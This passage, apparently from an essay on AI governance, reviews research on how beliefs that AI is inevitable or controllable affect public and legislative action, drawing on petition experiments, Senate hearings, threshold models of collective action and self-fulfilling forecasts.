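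Every statement ended with the politician promising suitable policies. That promise may have made readers feel less need to sign anything, although the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message. The effects on policy opinions had also disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did when given a link at the end of the survey. The researchers couldn't connect the signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

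In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which AI risks would most motivate people to act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans, four at a time. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did very well. Human extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

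This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how many people any of them would persuade. A message could come first even if nobody acted on it. Still, it is surprising that extinction ranked low, because two-thirds of the people in the Future of Life Institute survey called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. People can evidently find an argument convincing without feeling moved to act on it.

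Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but admit to having no direct experimental evidence of either effect for AI. Low efficacy could explain the result equally well, since a parent can do something about a child's chatbot but not much about extinction. In the team's focus groups, people worried about losing their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They believed they could act, but retraining would do nothing to slow AI.

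The paper recommends campaigning on everyday harms and then pressing for rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. It acknowledges that such a campaign could win age limits for chatbots and go no further.

Neither experiment varied whether people thought AI could be stopped, so neither shows that fatalism about AI makes people passive. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to receive either the best case that AI is inevitable or the best case that societies can refuse it. Everyone would get the same information about the dangers, and the researchers would count how many people in each group contacted a legislator.

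### What senators ruled out

Legislators' beliefs matter more than most people's because legislators decide which proposals get a hearing. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped by theme what witnesses and senators said in six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, which included about 15 hours of testimony. One common theme was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image in another hearing.

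At a Senate subcommittee hearing he chaired, Richard Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted a pause on AI and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". Two of those experts, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the hearing. Blumenthal's reason was that AI had become a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Congress can write rules and pay for enforcers, so he was citing a problem Congress could fix as a reason a pause wouldn't happen.

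Leach concludes that the assumption of inevitability led senators to dismiss slowing AI down. Blumenthal clearly dismissed a pause, but it is less clear that he did so because he believed in inevitability. He may have found too few votes for a pause, or thought it was a bad idea and called it impossible because that was easier to say. Leach's method shows what people said and how often a theme came up, but not what they would have proposed if they had believed something else.

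Leach also goes too far in suggesting that Blumenthal wouldn't consider regulation to limit AI companies. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing the most advanced models. The proposal never became law, but a licensing body could have refused or delayed a model. The belief that AI was coming seems to have narrowed the discussion from whether companies should build it to what conditions they should meet.

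### Beliefs about other people

People also decide whether to act by guessing what others will do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with a threshold, the number of others who must act before a person joins in.

Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a public letter asking their company to delay a model. One will sign even if nobody else has, another will sign once one person has, and so on up to the last, who will sign only once the other 99 have.

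1. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs without waiting for anyone.
2. The employee with a threshold of 1 sees one signature and signs.
3. That makes two signatures, so the employee with a threshold of 2 signs.
4. This continues until all 100 have signed.

If the employee with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first employee would sign, nobody would be willing to be second, and the letter would end with one signature. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. A survey would show almost identical opinions in the two workplaces, but someone who saw only the letters would think that one workforce was united and the other indifferent.

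Granovetter found the same sudden jumps with less artificial numbers. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, only about four people in 100 end up acting when the standard deviation is 12, but almost everybody does when it is 13. With the wider spread, a few more people are willing to act early, and they bring in the rest. This is one reason it is hard to predict whether a movement will form from a poll showing that 64% of people think AI is moving too fast.

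The model assumes that people can see how many others have acted. Before anyone has acted, people have to guess how many others will, and they may guess badly. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk (2024) measured the error in such guesses about climate change, using a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. On average, 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but they thought only 43% of their fellow citizens would.

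An error of that size could prevent action that most people want. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 69 would support a climate levy if they expected at least half the town to support it too. If everyone believes that only 43 would, nobody supports the levy, but if they learn that the number is 69, all 69 do. Real people vary much more in how much support they need to expect from others, so correcting their beliefs would have a smaller effect.

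The same four economists tested such a correction in the United States. They told randomly chosen people how many Americans were actually trying to fight global warming or thought that others should. Those people then gave more to a climate charity, though donating is a smaller sacrifice than striking or resigning.

Learning that others will act can also make people stay at home. Before a democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to attend. They then told a randomly chosen group how many fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that they had underestimated the number became less likely to go. They may have felt that their attendance was no longer needed.

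Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much others' participation helps the next person. An employee who signs a letter alone risks dismissal, but each signature makes the next one safer. This fits the threshold model and may help explain why OpenAI's staff signed so quickly in 2023. Someone considering joining a large march gains less from each extra marcher because the march is already safe.

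Battiston and colleagues found some sign that people's guesses about others matter for AI too. Participants, including those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected it to attract far fewer signatures than the other two. The researchers think this probably explains why the optimistic statement didn't persuade more optimists to sign it. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing what people expected.

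### Predictions that change the outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how customers who believe a healthy bank will fail can make it fail by all withdrawing their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The belief that AI could not be stopped may have contributed to the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Seven years later the company released ChatGPT, and Google hurried to produce its own chatbot. OpenAI thus made AI harder to stop. This is better evidence than most because Altman gave the belief as a reason before he acted. But he may also have wanted to build AI for other reasons, which would have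 made it convenient for him to believe that AI was inevitable.

A forecast can also fulfil itself by helping companies coordinate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared roadmaps based on that trend. A company that made chip-making equipment could invest in the next generation because it expected its customers and suppliers to be ready for it. The forecast gave companies a timetable that each feared falling behind, though the laws of physics still limited what they could make.

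Claims that a pause is impossible may also discourage people from pursuing one. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is partly predicting what companies like his own will do. Because a pause would need his cooperation, an official who hears this from him has a good reason to stop working on one.

A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the warning had been foolish, and others that it had worked. It did lead engineers to find and fix many faulty systems. But countries that spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures, so the warning probably prevented less than its defenders think.

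Many writers expect a technological singularity, a point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms everything. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that a social singularity could come first. He means a sudden change in society that people bring about because they fear the technological one is coming. They might strike, vote for bans or revolt, and so delay or prevent the technological singularity.

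He mainly disputes forecasts in which people gradually lose control to AI and hardly resist. He considers this unlikely given how people responded to earlier technologies. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. But he also expects a bloc of people whose incomes depend on AI to defend it.

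Jedlička's idea of a social singularity is a useful correction to forecasts that leave people out, but he offers no data, and not all of his examples support it. The machine-breakers lost, and he acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen whatever it opposed. The idea is also hard to test, because he could credit the social singularity if AI stops and say that people ignored the warnings if AI arrives anyway. It would be easier to test if it predicted where resistance would be strongest, for example in the occupations or countries that lose the most jobs.

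A public warning doesn't have to be wrong just because people react to it. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40% if nobody does anything, and that public alarm removes a share of the risk equal to the published forecast. A forecast of 40% would then reduce the real risk to 24%, and the forecaster would look alarmist. A forecast *x* that allows for the reaction has to satisfy

*x* = 0.4 × (1 − *x*), which gives *x* ≈ 29%

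The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that, under fairly general conditions, a public forecast can take people's reactions to it into account and still be correct. Such a forecast about AI would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how strongly the public would react. It is simpler to say how large the risk would be if nobody acted, which stays true even if people then act.

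When beliefs are self-fulfilling, two different forecasts can both be accurate. For example, a campaign for an AI law might have a 60% chance of success if its supporters think it can succeed and a 5% chance if they don't. The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts would each be accurate if supporters shared that view. Past failures are then weak evidence that the next campaign will fail, unless the people in those earlier campaigns thought they could win.

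### Confidence that becomes complacency

People can be so confident in human control that they see no need to act, though advocates of restraint sometimes write as if more confidence were always better. A fatalist might put the chance of an AI disaster at 90% whether or not anyone campaigns for safety, and a complacent person might put it at 2% either way. Neither thinks campaigning would make a difference, so neither campaigns. Perceived efficacy requires believing that the outcome is still open and that effort would change it.

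The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that a major cause of the Fukushima nuclear accident was a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were too safe for such an accident to happen. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but it asked for more research instead of building higher ones. The expense of sea walls was probably another reason for the delay, but the assumption of safety made it much easier to justify.

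An AI company that trusts its safeguards too much could make a similar mistake. Overconfidence could explain why OpenAI left some of its training unmonitored, but haste could also explain it.

Hearing about a possible solution to a problem can lead people to do more about it themselves. Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz (2016) tested a common objection to geoengineering, that people who learn about it will do less to cut emissions. In an experiment in Germany with more than 650 people, they told some participants about spraying particles into the stratosphere. Those participants then spent more of their own money on offsetting emissions than the others did. The researchers think the idea of spraying frightened them. A less alarming solution might have led people to do less.

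The Future of Life Institute survey shows only a hint of complacency about AI. Of all respondents, 23% thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 36% of those who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert and 31% of those who scored lowest on the test of what AI can do. These two groups were also among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46% and 39%. Perhaps they saw less need for rules because they didn't expect the most dangerous systems to arrive. But many of the self-described experts may work with AI and like it for other reasons, and a single survey can't show which belief came first.
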